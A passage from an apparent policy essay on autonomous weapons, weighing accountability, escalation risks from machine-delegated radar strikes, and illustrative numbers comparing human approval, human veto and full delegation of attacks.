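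Campaigners doubt that anyone can be held responsible for an attack without having control over it. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, lists the erosion of accountability among the dangers of autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots told the Geneva talks in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. Requiring a person to approve each attack doesn't fully solve the problem. As Sparrow notes, a pilot may depend on software to identify hostile objects, and it is then unclear how far he is responsible when the software is wrong.

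### Attacks that look like the start of a larger one

Air campaigns often begin with attacks on the enemy's radars. In January 1991, American helicopters destroyed Iraqi early-warning radars minutes before the main air attack. A general who loses five radars in four minutes has good reason to expect bombers, and may fire his own missiles before he loses those too. The ICRC lists escalation among the risks of losing human control over the use of force, but only in general terms.

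Delegating attacks to a machine could make the enemy more likely to mistake a limited attack for a larger one. Suppose a carrier attacks one radar during a border crisis and the enemy, fearing a larger strike, switches on four others. If nearby carriers have orders to attack any radar of that type that transmits, they might attack all four before either government knows about the first attack.

Attacking some radars carries a greater risk. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian radar at Armavir that watches for ballistic missiles. American officials were concerned because Russia relies on such radars to warn of a nuclear attack. Russia did not treat the strike as the start of one, but a commander would be reckless to leave that kind of target to a machine.

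A defender of delegation could reply that in an open war the enemy already expects attacks on its radars, so one more reveals little, and that pilots with standing orders can also escalate a crisis. A government could forbid delegation until fighting has begun, and a limit of one or two attacks per mission would stop the chain reaction described above. Commanders can also leave early-warning radars off the target list.

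Using uncrewed aircraft may calm a crisis. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike. He said it would probably have killed about 150 people, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. But governments may also send uncrewed aircraft into places where they wouldn't risk a pilot, and so have more such incidents. The escalation objection is therefore strongest in a crisis and much weaker in a war already under way.

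### Delegation, approval or veto

A commander who rejects delegation can require a person to approve each attack, or let the carrier attack unless a person stops it. Some illustrative numbers show what he gains and loses. Suppose the software proposes 100 targets, of which 88 are air defence vehicles, the same share as in the earlier two-sensor example. The supervisor can respond in time in 70% of cases. When she can, she accepts 95% of the correct proposals and 20% of the wrong ones.

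| Arrangement | Air defence vehicles attacked | Other vehicles attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Approval required | 58.5 | 1.7 |
| Attack unless vetoed | 84.9 | 5.3 |
| Delegated, no veto | 88 | 12 |

Replacing required approval with a veto adds about 26 correct attacks and nearly 4 wrong ones. Then removing the veto adds only about 3 more correct attacks but nearly 7 more wrong ones. If a supervisor can sometimes be reached, there is little reason to remove her veto, unless the radio link would expose the carrier to the enemy.

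If a better link let the supervisor respond in time in 95% of cases, mandatory approval would lead to about 79 correct attacks and 2.3 wrong ones. A force that wants to hit more launchers may therefore do better to invest in radios and payload operators than to give up approval. Better software favours delegation. If 99 of the 100 proposals were correct and the supervisor could still respond in time in only 70% of cases, delegation would add about 33 correct attacks and less than one wrong attack compared with approval.

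The table probably makes the veto look more effective than it is, because it assumes that the supervisor stops every attack she would have refused to approve. She may hesitate or miss the alert, and the attack goes ahead if she doesn't respond in time.

Rieks describes both arrangements in the Ethics and Armed Forces interview without clearly separating them. He calls the pilot the human in the loop who makes the ultimate decision, which suggests that the pilot must approve an attack. He also wants the machine to operate largely autonomously while the pilot can always override it, which is a veto. He points out that human intervention can do harm, too. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany after an air traffic controller's instruction contradicted the automatic collision warning in one of them. But that warning system worked because both aircraft carried equipment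 that reported their heights to each other. An enemy launcher sends no such reports, so the accident is weak evidence for trusting recognition software over a payload operator.

Mandatory approval is the better choice when the target list includes lorries or generators, when people live nearby, when the two sides are not yet at war, or when the target will still be there in ten minutes. A veto is easier to defend when the area is almost empty, the target is a radar or launcher that threatens a crewed aircraft, and the supervisor has a clear image and enough time to act on it.

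Before letting the carrier attack without a human veto, a commander would need evidence that it can't keep a link, that nobody lives in the search area, that no civilian or friendly radar there resembles the target type, and that the software has passed tests against deception. The commander would also need a reason why jamming the radar or holding back the strike group would not be enough.
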